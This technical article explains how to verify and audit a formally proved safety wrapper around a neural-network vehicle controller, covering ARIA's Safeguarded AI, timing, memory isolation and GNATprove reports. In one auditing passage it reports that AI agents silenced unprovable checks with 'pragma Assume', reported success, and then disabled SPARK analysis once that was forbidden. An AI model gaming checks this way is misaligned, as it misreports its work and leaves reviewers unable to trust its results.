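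Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. The talk supports formal methods as one part of a portfolio but criticises exaggerated claims about them. One example is an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has.

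Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main reply is that a world model has to be correct but not exact, so it can specify a range that certainly contains the true value. For the example vehicle, a model in which the brakes achieve anything from 3 to 8 m/s² is less precise than one that assumes exactly 4, but it is true on more roads. Ammann argues that showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell is enough to show that it can't infect people, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

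Ammann's second reply is to watch for errors in the model during operation and switch to a backup controller if observations deviate from the model's predictions. This works well for the brakes, because the vehicle can measure how quickly it slows down. It does not work for an obstacle that no sensor detects, because the observations match the predictions until the impact.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the related criticism that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if all the world models a system can consider are wrong in some important respect. A range that certainly contains the truth would prevent this, but the certainty has to come from measurements and scientific knowledge. Engineers can get these for braking on a test track, but nobody knows how to draw up such a range for everything a camera might see on a public road. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety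 Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas but says that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct".

The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their titles. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

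### The state of ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its supporters hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", much like a wrapper.

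In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later also cancelled the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann has taken over as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

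Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, conceding that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on using AI agents to produce verified software, initially for cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight such projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

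Physical control is still a later goal. The revised plan describes a system whose main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller are covered together by a safety certificate. This is essentially the design of the example vehicle. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will issue another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

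## Timing, memory and hardware outside the proof

A safety case for the example vehicle must cover the computer as well as the code. GNATprove analyses source code and assumes that the target machine runs it on time, with enough memory, without interference from other programs, and with the arithmetic used in the proof.

### Deadlines and a separate clock

GNATprove can prove that a subprogram terminates, but not how long it takes. A loop that runs ten billion times at one nanosecond per pass does terminate, but only after ten seconds, during which the vehicle travels 100 m. AdaCore lists temporal properties among those that are hard to express in contracts.

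GNATprove also assumes, without proof, that `Read_Request` returns. If `Read_Request` runs the network itself and the graphics processor hangs, the wrapper never reaches the line that applies the brakes.

The remedy is to let the network run in a program of its own and leave each request in a mailbox, while the wrapper runs on its own clock. In outline:

```ada
task body Control_Loop is
   Next    : Time := Clock;
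   Message : Request_Message;
   Fresh   : Boolean;
   Value   : Command;
begin
   loop
      delay until Next;
      Read_Mailbox (Message, Fresh);   --  copies, never waits
      if Fresh then
         Value := Checked_Command (Message);
      else
         Value := -4.0;                --  baseline command
      end if;
      Send (Value);
      Reset_Watchdog;
      Next := Next + Milliseconds (100);
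   end loop;
end Control_Loop;
```

`Fresh` is the result of the tests on the message's counter and time, and `Checked_Command` applies the limits and the stopping-distance rule. If the network hangs just after it delivers a request, the wrapper uses that request once and brakes in the next cycle. `delay until` waits until a fixed time. A plain delay of 0.1 seconds would start only after the work was done, so every cycle would be longer than the 0.1 seconds in the stopping-distance rule.

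The mailbox must not depend on a lock that the network's program can hold. If the program hung while holding the lock, the wrapper would wait forever.

The wrapper can also stop, for example because it runs out of memory or the processor fails. A watchdog covers this case: a hardware timer that triggers an action when it reaches zero, unless a program keeps resetting it. In the vehicle, the brake unit could have a 0.15-second watchdog and brake fully when it expires. The reset belongs at the end of the control loop, as in the code above, because a separate timer interrupt would keep resetting the watchdog after the loop had hung. The stopping-distance threshold has to include the watchdog's delay, as it does for any late override.

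### Worst-case execution time

The loop body also has to finish well before the next cycle. Its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take, depends on more than the source code. The same Ada statement may take a nanosecond if its data is in the processor's cache and a hundred if it is not. A different compiler or optimisation setting produces different instructions with different timing.

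Engineers therefore analyse the compiled program with a separate tool. The tool reconstructs the possible paths through the instructions and takes an upper limit on the number of passes through each loop. It then uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each block of instructions, and finds the slowest path. Code written for GNATprove suits this analysis if its loops have fixed ranges, like the one that counts rejections among the last 600 requests. Engineers can instead time many runs and add a margin, which is easier, but the measurements may miss the slowest case.

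The wrapper may also have to wait while more urgent tasks run. Suppose its loop body takes at most 12 ms, and a communication task with higher priority takes up to 2 ms every 10 ms. The wrapper's longest response time R, in milliseconds, is the smallest solution of

```text
R = 12 + 2 × ⌈R / 10⌉
```

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The solution is 16 ms, because the communication task can run twice in that time. This is well within the 100 ms cycle, but the vehicle moves 16 cm in 16 ms, and the stopping-distance rule has to allow for that as well.

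Such calculations are much harder if the network shares the wrapper's chip. Even on another core, the network can slow the wrapper down by using the same memory heavily, so the 12 ms would have to include the worst interference the network can cause.

### Running out of memory

Each subprogram call takes space on the stack, an area of memory for local variables. If a developer adds a local copy of a camera image with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and three bytes per pixel, the copy needs 6.2 MB. With a 2 MB stack, the program fails at the first call, even if GNATprove has proved every check. GNATprove's termination proofs have the same gap because they assume that no memory allocation fails, according to AdaCore.

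AdaCore recommends a separate tool, GNATstack, for calculating how much stack a program needs. GNATstack does not cover the secondary stack, which GNAT uses for results whose size the caller does not know in advance, such as strings. A compiler restriction can forbid use of the secondary stack. It is easiest to avoid the heap, where programs allocate memory on request, and a wrapper as simple as the example does not need it. A program that does need the heap can allocate memory through a small function that catches the exception and reports the failure to its caller. Developers have to verify that function by other means, because GNATprove treats the exception handler as unreachable.

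The effect of a stack overflow depends on the settings. Many systems place a guard page at the end of the stack, and the processor stops any program that touches it. GCC's *Stack Overflow Checking* warns that a large local variable can extend past this page. The program might then write into memory that belongs to something else. The compiler switch `-fstack-check` adds instructions that raise an exception instead.

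NVIDIA closes the gap by requiring that no single stack allocation be larger than the guard area. An overflow then ends the whole Ada program before it can damage other data, which leaves the vehicle without a wrapper. NVIDIA's process also assumes that no availability requirement is rated above ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four safety levels for road vehicles. If the vehicle's safety depends on a command arriving every 0.1 seconds and that requirement is rated higher, something outside the process, such as the watchdog in the brake unit, has to ensure that safety.

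### Foreign code in the wrapper's memory

In June 2025, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a C++ library for running language models, fixed a flaw in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. A specially crafted model file could make the library write past the end of a buffer. If a library with such a flaw runs in the same program as the wrapper, it could overwrite any of the wrapper's variables. It could, for example, change the command after the safety check but before the call to `Send`. GNATprove would still report the wrapper as fully proved, because it assumes that foreign code changes only the data listed in its declaration.

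An accidental error can do the same damage as an attack. The protection depends on how far apart the two programs are:

| Arrangement | What protects the wrapper's memory | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One program | Nothing | Every line of the network's libraries |
| Two processes on a general operating system | Address tables that the system manages | The entire operating system kernel and its drivers |
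| Two partitions on a separation kernel | Address tables fixed in advance | A small kernel, its configuration and the processor |
| Two computers | They share no memory | The link between them, which carries only messages |

A separation kernel is a very small operating system kernel that gives each program, or partition, its own memory and share of processor time. Partitions can communicate only through channels declared in the configuration.

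### What the proofs of Muen and seL4 cover

Muen is an open-source separation kernel, mainly for Intel processors, written in SPARK. Its Swiss developer, codelabs, reports a proof that the source code contains no run-time errors and says that verification of other properties is still under way. The proof, which is Claim 1 applied to a kernel, does not show that Muen keeps partitions separate, because a kernel could give two partitions the same memory without any overflow or bad array index.

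In *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020), Haque, D'Souza and colleagues went further and proved separation under certain conditions. Muen's tools generate a system tailored to each configuration. The generator has about 41,000 lines and was not designed for verification, so the team left it unverified and checked its output.

They first used SPARK to prove that the kernel behaves like a simple ideal machine in which every partition has its own memory and runs on schedule. The proof holds for any configuration whose generated tables meet a set of conditions. The most important is that addresses in different partitions never map to the same physical memory, except for declared channels and data that cannot be changed. A second program then checks these conditions for a given configuration, in 5.6 seconds on average. It correctly rejected three configurations in which Muen's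 version 0.9 had set up undeclared shared memory. The whole effort took three to four person-years.

For the vehicle, such a proof means that a stray write from the network's partition cannot change the wrapper's variables and that the network cannot use up the wrapper's processor time. Muen runs its partitions in a fixed cycle using a hardware timer, so the wrapper could have the first 20 ms of every 100 ms to itself.

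The proof assumes that the processor's address translation and virtualisation features work as Haque and colleagues modelled them. It also assumes that the whole system halts if any partition does something illegal, such as accessing an invalid address. In this model, a crash in the network's partition stops the wrapper too. The wrapper's memory remains intact, but no further command reaches the brakes, and the watchdog has to stop the vehicle.

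The microkernel seL4, written in C rather than SPARK, has stronger proofs. Its developers proved that the C code does exactly what its specification requires. For some processors, they also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code and that no program can change another's data without permission. They report that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009. They did find errors in unverified configurations, such as those for several processor cores, and in other unverified parts, such as the code that starts the kernel. A team that wants to rely on these proofs must therefore use a verified configuration. It must also set the permissions correctly, because the kernel will let the network overwrite the wrapper if the permissions allow it.

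A graphics processor creates a further problem because it can read and write memory directly, bypassing the address tables that restrict ordinary programs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that such devices must be absent or well behaved. For the proof to apply to a system that includes them, developers have to verify the devices' drivers. Muen uses Intel's VT-d feature to control which memory a device can reach. The simplest solution for the vehicle is to put the graphics processor and the wrapper on separate boards, connected by a link that carries only messages.

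### Tasks that GNATprove does not know about

Separate memory also prevents most data races, in which two tasks use the same variable at the same time and at least one changes it. SPARK restricts concurrency, and AdaCore says GNATprove can rule out data races and deadlocks in code that follows the restrictions. This applies only to tasks that GNATprove can identify, which do not include threads that a C program creates.

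Suppose the current command is 0 m/s², and a C thread calls `Next_Command` at the same moment as the wrapper's task. Both calls read 0. One receives a request for +2 and sends +0.5, and the other receives a request for −2 and sends −0.5. Each call satisfies its contract, which allows a change of 0.5, but the actuators receive a jump of 1 m/s².

AdaCore requires developers to ensure that outside tasks never make such conflicting calls on unsynchronised data. A lock helps only if the C code uses it too. It is simpler to have one task own all of the wrapper's variables and everything else communicate with it through the mailbox. In NVIDIA's process, the software architects are responsible for this issue, and developers assume it has been handled when they verify the individual parts.

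### Arithmetic on the target machine

The proof assumes that the processor rounds every result to single or double precision. AdaCore warns that on some Intel-compatible processors, the program may calculate intermediate results with extra digits by default. This can make the postcondition of `Limit_Change` false even though GNATprove proved it, because the postcondition holds only if the contract and the code round `Previous + 0.5` in the same way. If the program evaluates the contract with extra digits, the upper limit stays unrounded, and a command that the code rounded up exceeds it. With GNAT, the switches `-msse2 -mfpmath=sse` prevent this.

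Foreign code can also change the processor's rounding mode. If a C function switches to rounding upwards and returns without switching back, the wrapper's later calculations round upwards too. Running the network in a separate process avoids this, because each process has its own setting. Even in a shared process, `Limit_Command` would be unaffected because it only compares numbers, and `Needed_Gap` would change by a tiny fraction of a millimetre, which is within the 0.001 m margin.

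When a program converts numbers to integers using Ada's `'Machine_Rounding`, a number halfway between two integers may be rounded either way. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23's *SPARK unspecified behaviours* (2021) notes that GNATprove and GNAT both round away from zero, so −2.5 becomes −3. Anyone using a different compiler has to check that it does the same.

The sizes of integer types can differ too. Suppose a developer runs GNATprove on a 64-bit computer, where the type `Long_Integer` has 64 bits, but the wrapper runs on a 32-bit chip, where `Long_Integer` has 32. A microsecond counter of this type would take almost 300,000 years to overflow on the first machine, but only 36 minutes on the second. GNATprove can use the target's sizes, but only if the developer specifies the target. NVIDIA requires the target and the compiler switches to be in a single project file that both GNATprove and the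 compiler read.

### Receiving floating-point requests without floating point

NVIDIA's process avoids most of these arithmetic questions by allowing floating point in SPARK code only as an exception. A checking tool reports every use as a violation of the `No_Floating_Point` rule. NVIDIA's *Requirements Concerning Tool Switches* explains that the rule exists to find code that needs manual review, so floating point is not banned outright. Developers must justify any exception, and reviewers must confirm that the compiler, operating system and processor follow the floating-point standard.

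The process is also a disadvantage for floating-point code because it permits only the solvers Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3. Developers cannot use Colibri, which helped Fumex and colleagues with their floating-point examples, because its use is not qualified for safety work.

According to GCC, the restriction covers floating-point types as well as operations, so the wrapper cannot declare a variable for a floating-point request. It has to receive an integer instead, either the raw bits or a scaled number. The wrapper's proof then needs fewer assumptions about the processor, but if the number is scaled, the C code must test for NaN.

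The wrapper can still use Ada's fixed-point types. GNU's *implementation defined characteristics* states that GNAT performs fixed-point operations using only integer instructions if the scale is a ratio of two integers that are not too large. A scale of 1/1,000 meets this condition.

Even the stopping-distance rule works with plain integers. Let d be the distance in millimetres, v the speed in millimetres per second and u the request in millimetres per second squared. For a cycle of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², multiplying the rule by 800,000 removes all fractions:

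```text
800,000 d  ≥  80,000 v + 4,000 u + (10 v + u)²
```

At 10 m/s and a request of +2 m/s², the right-hand side is 11,212,000,000, so d must be at least 14,015 mm, the same threshold as before. The case where the vehicle stops before the end of the cycle again needs its own formula. The comparison involves no rounding, so the proof needs no margin for it. The numbers are too large for 32-bit integers, so GNATprove would report the overflow and the developer would have to use a 64-bit type. The sensor readings still need rounding to whole millimetres, and the safe choice is to round the speed up and the distance down.

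### The compiler and the hardware

GNATprove's guarantees apply to the source program. AdaCore says that developers need separate assurance that the object code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the source. The developers of seL4 cite a study that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. By early 2011, the study had found that every compiler tested except CompCert, which has its own correctness proof, sometimes produced wrong machine code.

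One practical safeguard against compiler errors in Ada is to have the compiled program check its contracts during testing. On British military projects, Capgemini Engineering proved the code free of run-time errors and then ran the integration tests with the contracts switched on. This would expose a compiler error that made a contract false during a test. The tests cover only the inputs that the testers choose, so they are much weaker evidence about the compiled program than the proof is about the source code. The released program may also differ from the tested one if the developers switch the contracts off and recompile.

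Finally, the processor and memory can fail while the program runs. In single precision, −4 and +4 differ in only one bit. If radiation flips that bit after the wrapper has checked the command, the actuators receive a command to accelerate when the vehicle needs to brake. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit. A checksum on the message to the actuators detects a change in transit, and the motor's electronics can reject any command above +2.

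Many safety-critical systems detect faults inside the processor by running two cores in lockstep. Both execute the same instructions, and a circuit stops the system or raises an alarm if their results differ. Lockstep does not detect errors in the program, such as a wrong stopping-distance formula, because both cores compute the same wrong result.

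## Auditing a claim that the wrapper is proved

Suppose a supplier delivers the example wrapper with a GNATprove report that lists no unproved checks, and the buyer has to decide how far to trust the report. A developer who cannot prove a check can mark it as reviewed, tell GNATprove to assume the missing fact, or take the code out of SPARK. Any of these removes the check from the count of unproved checks.

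Two published accounts are unusually frank about how defects get past the proof. Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty (2017), in *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider*, describe the software of StratoX, a weather balloon that carries its sensors in a small glider. At an altitude of more than 10 km, the glider separates, stabilises itself and returns to its launch site. Temperatures fall to −50 °C and winds can exceed 100 km/h, so the team could hardly test the software under realistic conditions and used GNATprove from the start. After three months, GNATprove had proved 88.8 per cent of 3,981 checks, but most of the mistakes the team describes could also go undetected with every check proved. The other account is Philipp's, about the security software that AI agents wrote, in which GNATprove left nothing unproved.

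### Which code GNATprove analysed

GNATprove writes its results to `gnatprove.out`. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, a switch adds the date, the tool's version and the full command line. The auditor needs these to tell whether the report belongs to the released code and whether someone ran the tool with its warnings switched off. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of the company's published process for SPARK software in vehicles, tells developers to delete all intermediate files before the official run so that no outdated results get into the report. Rerunning the analysis is better than relying on the report, and if the developers kept GNATprove's session files, the `--replay` option rechecks the stored proofs.

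Below the summary table, the file lists the units and subprograms that GNATprove analysed. This list matters more than the percentage above it. According to the release notes of adacovex, a small open-source project, 576 of 576 checks were proved in 48 units, but the analysis skipped another 100 units. That may be reasonable, but the 100 per cent does not cover the skipped units. In StratoX, 82 per cent of the subprogram bodies in the flight application were in SPARK, but only 30 per cent were across the whole program, including the drivers and the run-time library.

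A developer can exclude code from the analysis by writing `SPARK_Mode => Off` or by never switching SPARK on for a file. The annotations `Skip_Proof` and `Skip_Flow_And_Proof` are easier to overlook, because the code stays in SPARK while GNATprove skips part of the analysis. NVIDIA has reviewers search for all of these, and each needs a comment explaining why there was no straightforward way to keep the code in the proof.

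The auditor can follow one request from the mailbox to the actuators and mark every subprogram along that path that GNATprove did not analyse. `Read_Request` will be marked because it is written in C, and so will the driver that turns the command into an electrical signal. If `Limit_Command` is also marked, the report does not support Claim 2.

### Checks that people approved

The sample report in AdaCore's guide has 2,025 checks and none unproved, but GNATprove did not prove 19 of them. They are in a separate column, "Justified", because a developer vouched for them with an annotation like this:

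```ada
Margin := Gap - Needed_Gap (V, U);
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "overflow check might fail",
                 "both distances are below 1_000 m");
```

The second argument can also be `Intentional`, which means that the check can fail but the developers do not consider this a bug. GNATprove treats the two alike, but the difference matters greatly for Claim 1, because developers who mark a run-time check `Intentional` are admitting that the program may raise an error there.

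An annotation's position also affects which checks it covers. AdaCore warns that an annotation placed after an `if` statement applies to every branch, and one placed after a subprogram's body applies to the entire subprogram. The third argument selects messages by their text, so a short pattern such as "check" matches many of them. A broad annotation can also cover code added later, so if someone adds a line that can overflow, GNATprove may count the overflow check on that line as justified.

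A wrong justification can also hide other errors, because GNATprove assumes that every earlier check on the same path succeeded. If a program divides by Z twice in a row, GNATprove may report a possible division by zero at the first division and prove the second safe. This is reasonable while the run-time checks are on, since the program never reaches the second division with Z = 0.

In StratoX, this effect hid a real defect. The code that decoded GPS messages initialised an array, and GNATprove reported that the initialisation could fail. The developer suppressed this false alarm, but GNATprove then treated the code after the initialisation as practically unreachable and counted all the later checks as proved. A few lines further down, an off-by-one error in an array slice was certain to violate the precondition of the next call, yet GNATprove reported that precondition as proved. Becker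 and colleagues recommend leaving false alarms visible or, better, rewriting the code so that GNATprove can prove it.

By the time they published, newer versions of GNATprove no longer raised this false alarm. Since July 2019, the tool can also look for unreachable code after any branch, according to AdaCore's *SPARK 20 New Features List* (2021). The developer has to turn this on with `--proof-warnings=on`, because each test takes about a second. The danger remains, and AdaCore's current guide still warns about it.

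Assumed facts are harder to find than justified checks, because the "Justified" column does not count them. If a developer writes `pragma Assume` and GNATprove uses the assumed fact to prove a check, the check appears as proved. Suppose the wrapper counts milliseconds in a 32-bit integer:

```ada
pragma Assume (Ticks < Integer'Last, "vehicle restarts every day");
Ticks := Ticks + 1;
```

The counter overflows after just under 25 days. The assumption is probably true of a family car, but a robotaxi might stay switched on for a month.

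While working on ML-KEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, Philipp's agents silenced checks they could not prove with the same pragma, `pragma Assume`, and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and forbade it in the agents' instructions. The agents then switched SPARK off in many places. An automatic ban on switching it off would not have worked, because some code, such as network socket handling, has to stay outside SPARK. Preventing this misuse therefore depends on the agents' instructions and on human review.

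An auditor can find every `pragma Assume` in seconds with a text search, but a person has to judge each one. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* include checks that the condition assumes no more than the proof needs and that the developer has given a reason why it is always true. The developer also has to link each assumption to tests of whether it holds in practice, though a one-day test would not have exposed the problem with `Ticks`.

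### Contracts of the unanalysed code

The next question is what the proved code takes for granted about the excluded code. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, in *Explicit Assumptions*, propose writing each proof result as an implication, so that the conditions stay attached to the claim. For the wrapper's `Get_Command`, which calls the C function `Read_Request`, the implication looks roughly like this:

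```text
    Read_Request changes only the data it declares
and Read_Request raises no run-time error
and Read_Request fulfils its contract
and every caller of Get_Command meets its precondition
and every caller passes initialised data without aliases
implies
    Get_Command raises no run-time error
```

If GNATprove analyses the entire program, the proofs of the other subprograms supply all these conditions. Otherwise, people have to ensure that the remaining conditions hold. The format also lets a team trace a failure back to the claims it affects. If the network's library turns out to write to arbitrary memory, the first condition is false, and every claim that depends on it loses its support.

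GNATprove's `--assumptions` switch prints part of such a list. Some conditions apply without appearing in the source. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, if GNATprove has no body for a procedure and no contract to the contrary, it assumes the procedure returns and raises no exception.

Kanig and colleagues describe how the British company Altran UK secured such conditions in a large system that they call Project X. Its user-interface program had 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C. The team checked the C code against MISRA C, a set of rules for critical software, and covered the rest by other means:

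| What the SPARK code assumed about the C code | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| Parameter types match | Generated the Ada and C types from one description |
| Variables are initialised | Automatic MISRA checks |
| Outputs are within their declared ranges | Review and tests |
| No side effects | Automatic MISRA checks |
| The code uses only the data it declares | Review |
| The stated contract holds | Review and tests |
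| No run-time errors | Tests |

An auditor can ask for the same table for `Read_Request`. The evidence in the last row is uneven, since GNATprove covered run-time errors in the SPARK code for all permitted inputs, while the team had only tests for the C code. Kanig and colleagues consider the approach reliable in practice, but keeping the evidence up to date through several redesigns of the user interface took a lot of time and paperwork.

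### Contracts that contradict each other

A contradictory contract is more dangerous than a false one, because a solver can prove anything from a contradiction. Becker and colleagues give an example that looks harmless, a function with this postcondition:

```ada
function Next (X : Integer) return Integer with
  Post => Next'Result = X + 1;
```

If X is the largest integer, no result can satisfy the postcondition, but GNATprove still passed it to the solvers as an axiom about all integers. In the team's example, another procedure sets X to the largest integer, adds one, and then calls the function. The addition always overflows, but GNATprove reported it as proved. The only indication of a problem was a message about the function's own postcondition. If the function's body computes `X + 1`, the message appears on the body instead, and GNATprove reports the postcondition as proved.

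AdaCore's *Contracts of Functions in SPARK 2014* (2014) explains that a function cannot produce a contradictory axiom if it terminates, GNATprove has verified it completely, and it is not mutually recursive with another function. If the report has no unproved checks, the auditor can therefore concentrate on functions with justified checks or assumptions, and on imported functions whose contracts nobody has proved. An imported function with the postcondition `False` would be enough to prove the whole wrapper correct.

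SPARK now requires ordinary functions to terminate, and AdaCore's *SPARK 25 Release Notes* announced that GNATprove would automatically detect circular proofs that could cause such problems. With `--proof-warnings=on`, GNATprove also checks for preconditions, postconditions and assumptions that are always false. This check would probably miss the postcondition of `Next`, which is false for only one value of X.

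Auditors can check for contradictory assumptions by inserting `pragma Assert (False)` after each call to an imported function. If GNATprove proves the assertion, either the program cannot reach that line or the facts available there contradict each other. If GNATprove fails to prove it, that is only mild reassurance, because the solvers may have missed a contradiction, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of axioms is consistent.

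### Whether the contracts say what people wanted

The auditor can check whether a contract limits anything by breaking the code on purpose. After `return 2.0` in `Limit_Command` is changed to `return 20.0`, GNATprove should fail to prove the postcondition. If the report stays clean, no contract limits the command. This test finds missing contracts but not wrong ones, because a developer who forgot the same term in the code and in the contract would still have code that satisfies the contract.

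Clamps deserve particular attention because they can make a proof succeed while hiding a fault. The GPS receiver in StratoX sends the latitude as a 32-bit integer in ten-millionths of a degree, which can represent angles up to about 215 degrees. The program's latitude type ended at 90, so GNATprove reported a possible range error. Clamping the value, so that anything above 90 became 90, would have made the check succeed, but a glider with a faulty receiver might then have navigated as if it were at the North Pole. Becker and colleagues found that almost every clamp in their software hid a case that needed handling, usually because a requirement was missing.

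No version of GNATprove can fix this, because the clamped code has no run-time error. `Limit_Command` is also a clamp, so the auditor should ask which requirement specifies that the vehicle should accelerate when the network outputs an implausible 50 m/s². If there is none, nobody has decided what the vehicle should do in that case, and the clamp hides the omission.

Philipp's two best-documented defects, the FrodoKEM encoder and the swapped fields in the SSH key calculation, were also cases where the code didn't do what people wanted. For most of the collection, including every network protocol and every post-quantum scheme, GNATprove had established only the equivalent of Claim 1. A few simpler parts, such as the hash functions and the AES cipher, had full functional proofs.

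Tests that relied on other people's work caught both defects. The encoder was checked against official test data, and the key calculation against OpenSSH. This independence mattered because an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. For the vehicle, stopping distances measured on a test track can provide independent evidence. If `Needed_Gap` gives half the distance the vehicle needs, the measurements will show it, even if the code, the contract and the developer's own tests all agree.

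The headline figure of 49,280 proved obligations includes 5,039 from a hash map that people wrote. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the cost of human supervision by a factor of 20 to 40. The upper figure comes from the single comparison with a junior developer mentioned earlier, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. Counting the time spent on review and on writing instructions for the agents lowers it to about 20. Three of the modules together required about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. If other projects need similarly little time and money, buyers will receive many more clean reports, and most of the remaining human work will be comparing the contracts with the requirements.

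### The assumption list

AdaCore publishes a list of the assumptions GNATprove makes about the rest of the system. In StratoX, one of these assumptions was false. GNATprove had proved that a procedure for rotating gyroscope readings raised no errors, but the procedure sporadically raised an exception after a multiplication. Using a debugger, the team caught a case in which the result was about −8.7 × 10⁻⁴¹. Single precision can represent numbers this small only in a special format called subnormal. The processor supported this format, as the proof assumed, but a configuration file in the run-time library marked it as unsupported, so the run-time check rejected a correct result.

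This happened when the glider lay level and motionless on the ground for a while, which a flight test might never include. AdaCore has since corrected the library. AdaCore says GNATprove can also read the target's configuration automatically from recent run-time libraries, which makes mismatches between the proof and the target less likely. But if the configuration is wrong, GNATprove will read the wrong information, so somebody still has to check it against the processor's manual.

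NVIDIA's table, which matches each assumption to a step in the company's process, is the most complete public example of how to work through the list. For some of the assumptions, GNATprove guarantees a warning wherever they need review. For example, if it assumes that an unanalysed subprogram accesses no global data, it warns "assumed Global null". Developers may suppress the warning only with a written reason, and a reviewer has to confirm that the assumption holds. Every part of the code needs at least one reviewer who did not write it, and any answer other than a clear "yes" on the checklists means verification has failed.

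Some problems in the table are the responsibility of others, such as the software architects or the team that writes the C code. For these, an auditor has to check the other team's evidence. Conditions that nobody listed are worse, such as the Mars rover's unwritten rule that the motors had to be stopped before remote control began.

The list must also match the tool's version. NVIDIA's published table follows SPARK 24.1 as of May 2024. AdaCore's current list has several more items, including one about the `Potentially_Invalid` aspect that the wrapper uses to handle NaN. A team that copied the table for a wrapper written with SPARK 26 would miss that item.

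### Faults in the assembled system

The last step is to test the real wrapper on the real computer with deliberate faults. StratoX's developers thought that GNATprove was ready to replace unit tests, but they still needed tests of the integrated system. For the example vehicle, the auditor should ask for at least these:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| NaN | Make the C function return the bits `16#7FC0_0000#` | The wrapper commands −4 m/s² in the same cycle |
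| Silence | Stop the network's process | The wrapper uses the last request at most once, then commands −4 |
| Delay | Hold back every message for 0.3 seconds | The wrapper commands −4, because the sensor data is more than 0.2 seconds old |
| Frozen wrapper | Halt the wrapper's task | The brake unit's watchdog applies the brakes within 0.15 seconds |

The testers should measure the signal at the actuators, not the variable inside the program, because only the signal shows whether the driver changed the command or another program sent one. In the delay test, the message counter keeps increasing normally, so a wrapper that checks only the counter and not the time of the sensor readings fails the test. It also helps to try delays just above and below the limit and to start each fault at different points in the cycle.

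NVIDIA reruns its unit tests with contracts and validity checks switched on, and with a setting that fills uninitialised variables with invalid values where possible. The tests pass only if no exception occurs. This works well for finding false assumptions about code outside SPARK. In the NaN test, however, the compiler's extra checks could stop the program before the wrapper's own check runs, so testers should repeat the fault tests on the build that will go into the vehicle.

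### What certification accepts

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, recommends measuring how much of the code the tests execute, and its recommendations get stricter as the risk increases. NVIDIA argues that proof can replace this measurement where GNATprove has covered every formal requirement. If a component is written entirely in SPARK and GNATprove has proved all its safety requirements, NVIDIA's process requires no coverage figures, even at the highest safety level. NVIDIA does not consider this a deviation, because the standard recommends these measurements without strictly requiring them, but an assessor still has to agree.

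The main software standard for civil aircraft is DO-178C, published in 2011. Its supplement DO-333 sets out how a team can use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The team must justify the assumptions behind the proof and still run some tests on the target computer. Kanig and colleagues describe how to combine proof and testing. A subprogram counts as verified if it has passed its tests with sufficient coverage, or if the tools have proved its contract and the absence of run-time errors. Where a tested subprogram calls a proved one, or is called by one, the tests run with contract checking enabled.

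If proof replaces tests, an error in the prover could leave a fault undetected. Another companion standard, DO-330, therefore covers tool qualification, the evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its role. Qualification applies to a specific version of the tool used in a specific way. In its vehicle process, NVIDIA allows only qualified switches and checks the code against the known problems of the exact compiler version. An auditor should compare the command line in the report with the qualified settings.

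None of this is evidence about the neural network. ASTM F3269, whose current version dates from 2021, describes how to use run-time assurance to bound an aircraft function that is too complex to assure by the usual methods. It fits the wrapper well because the trusted parts are the monitor, the switch and the backup. It is an industry practice, not a regulation, so a manufacturer has to agree with the authority on how to apply it.

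Rules for machine learning itself are less settled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as non-binding guidance. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE also have a joint standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. Anyone citing these texts in a safety case should first check for newer editions.
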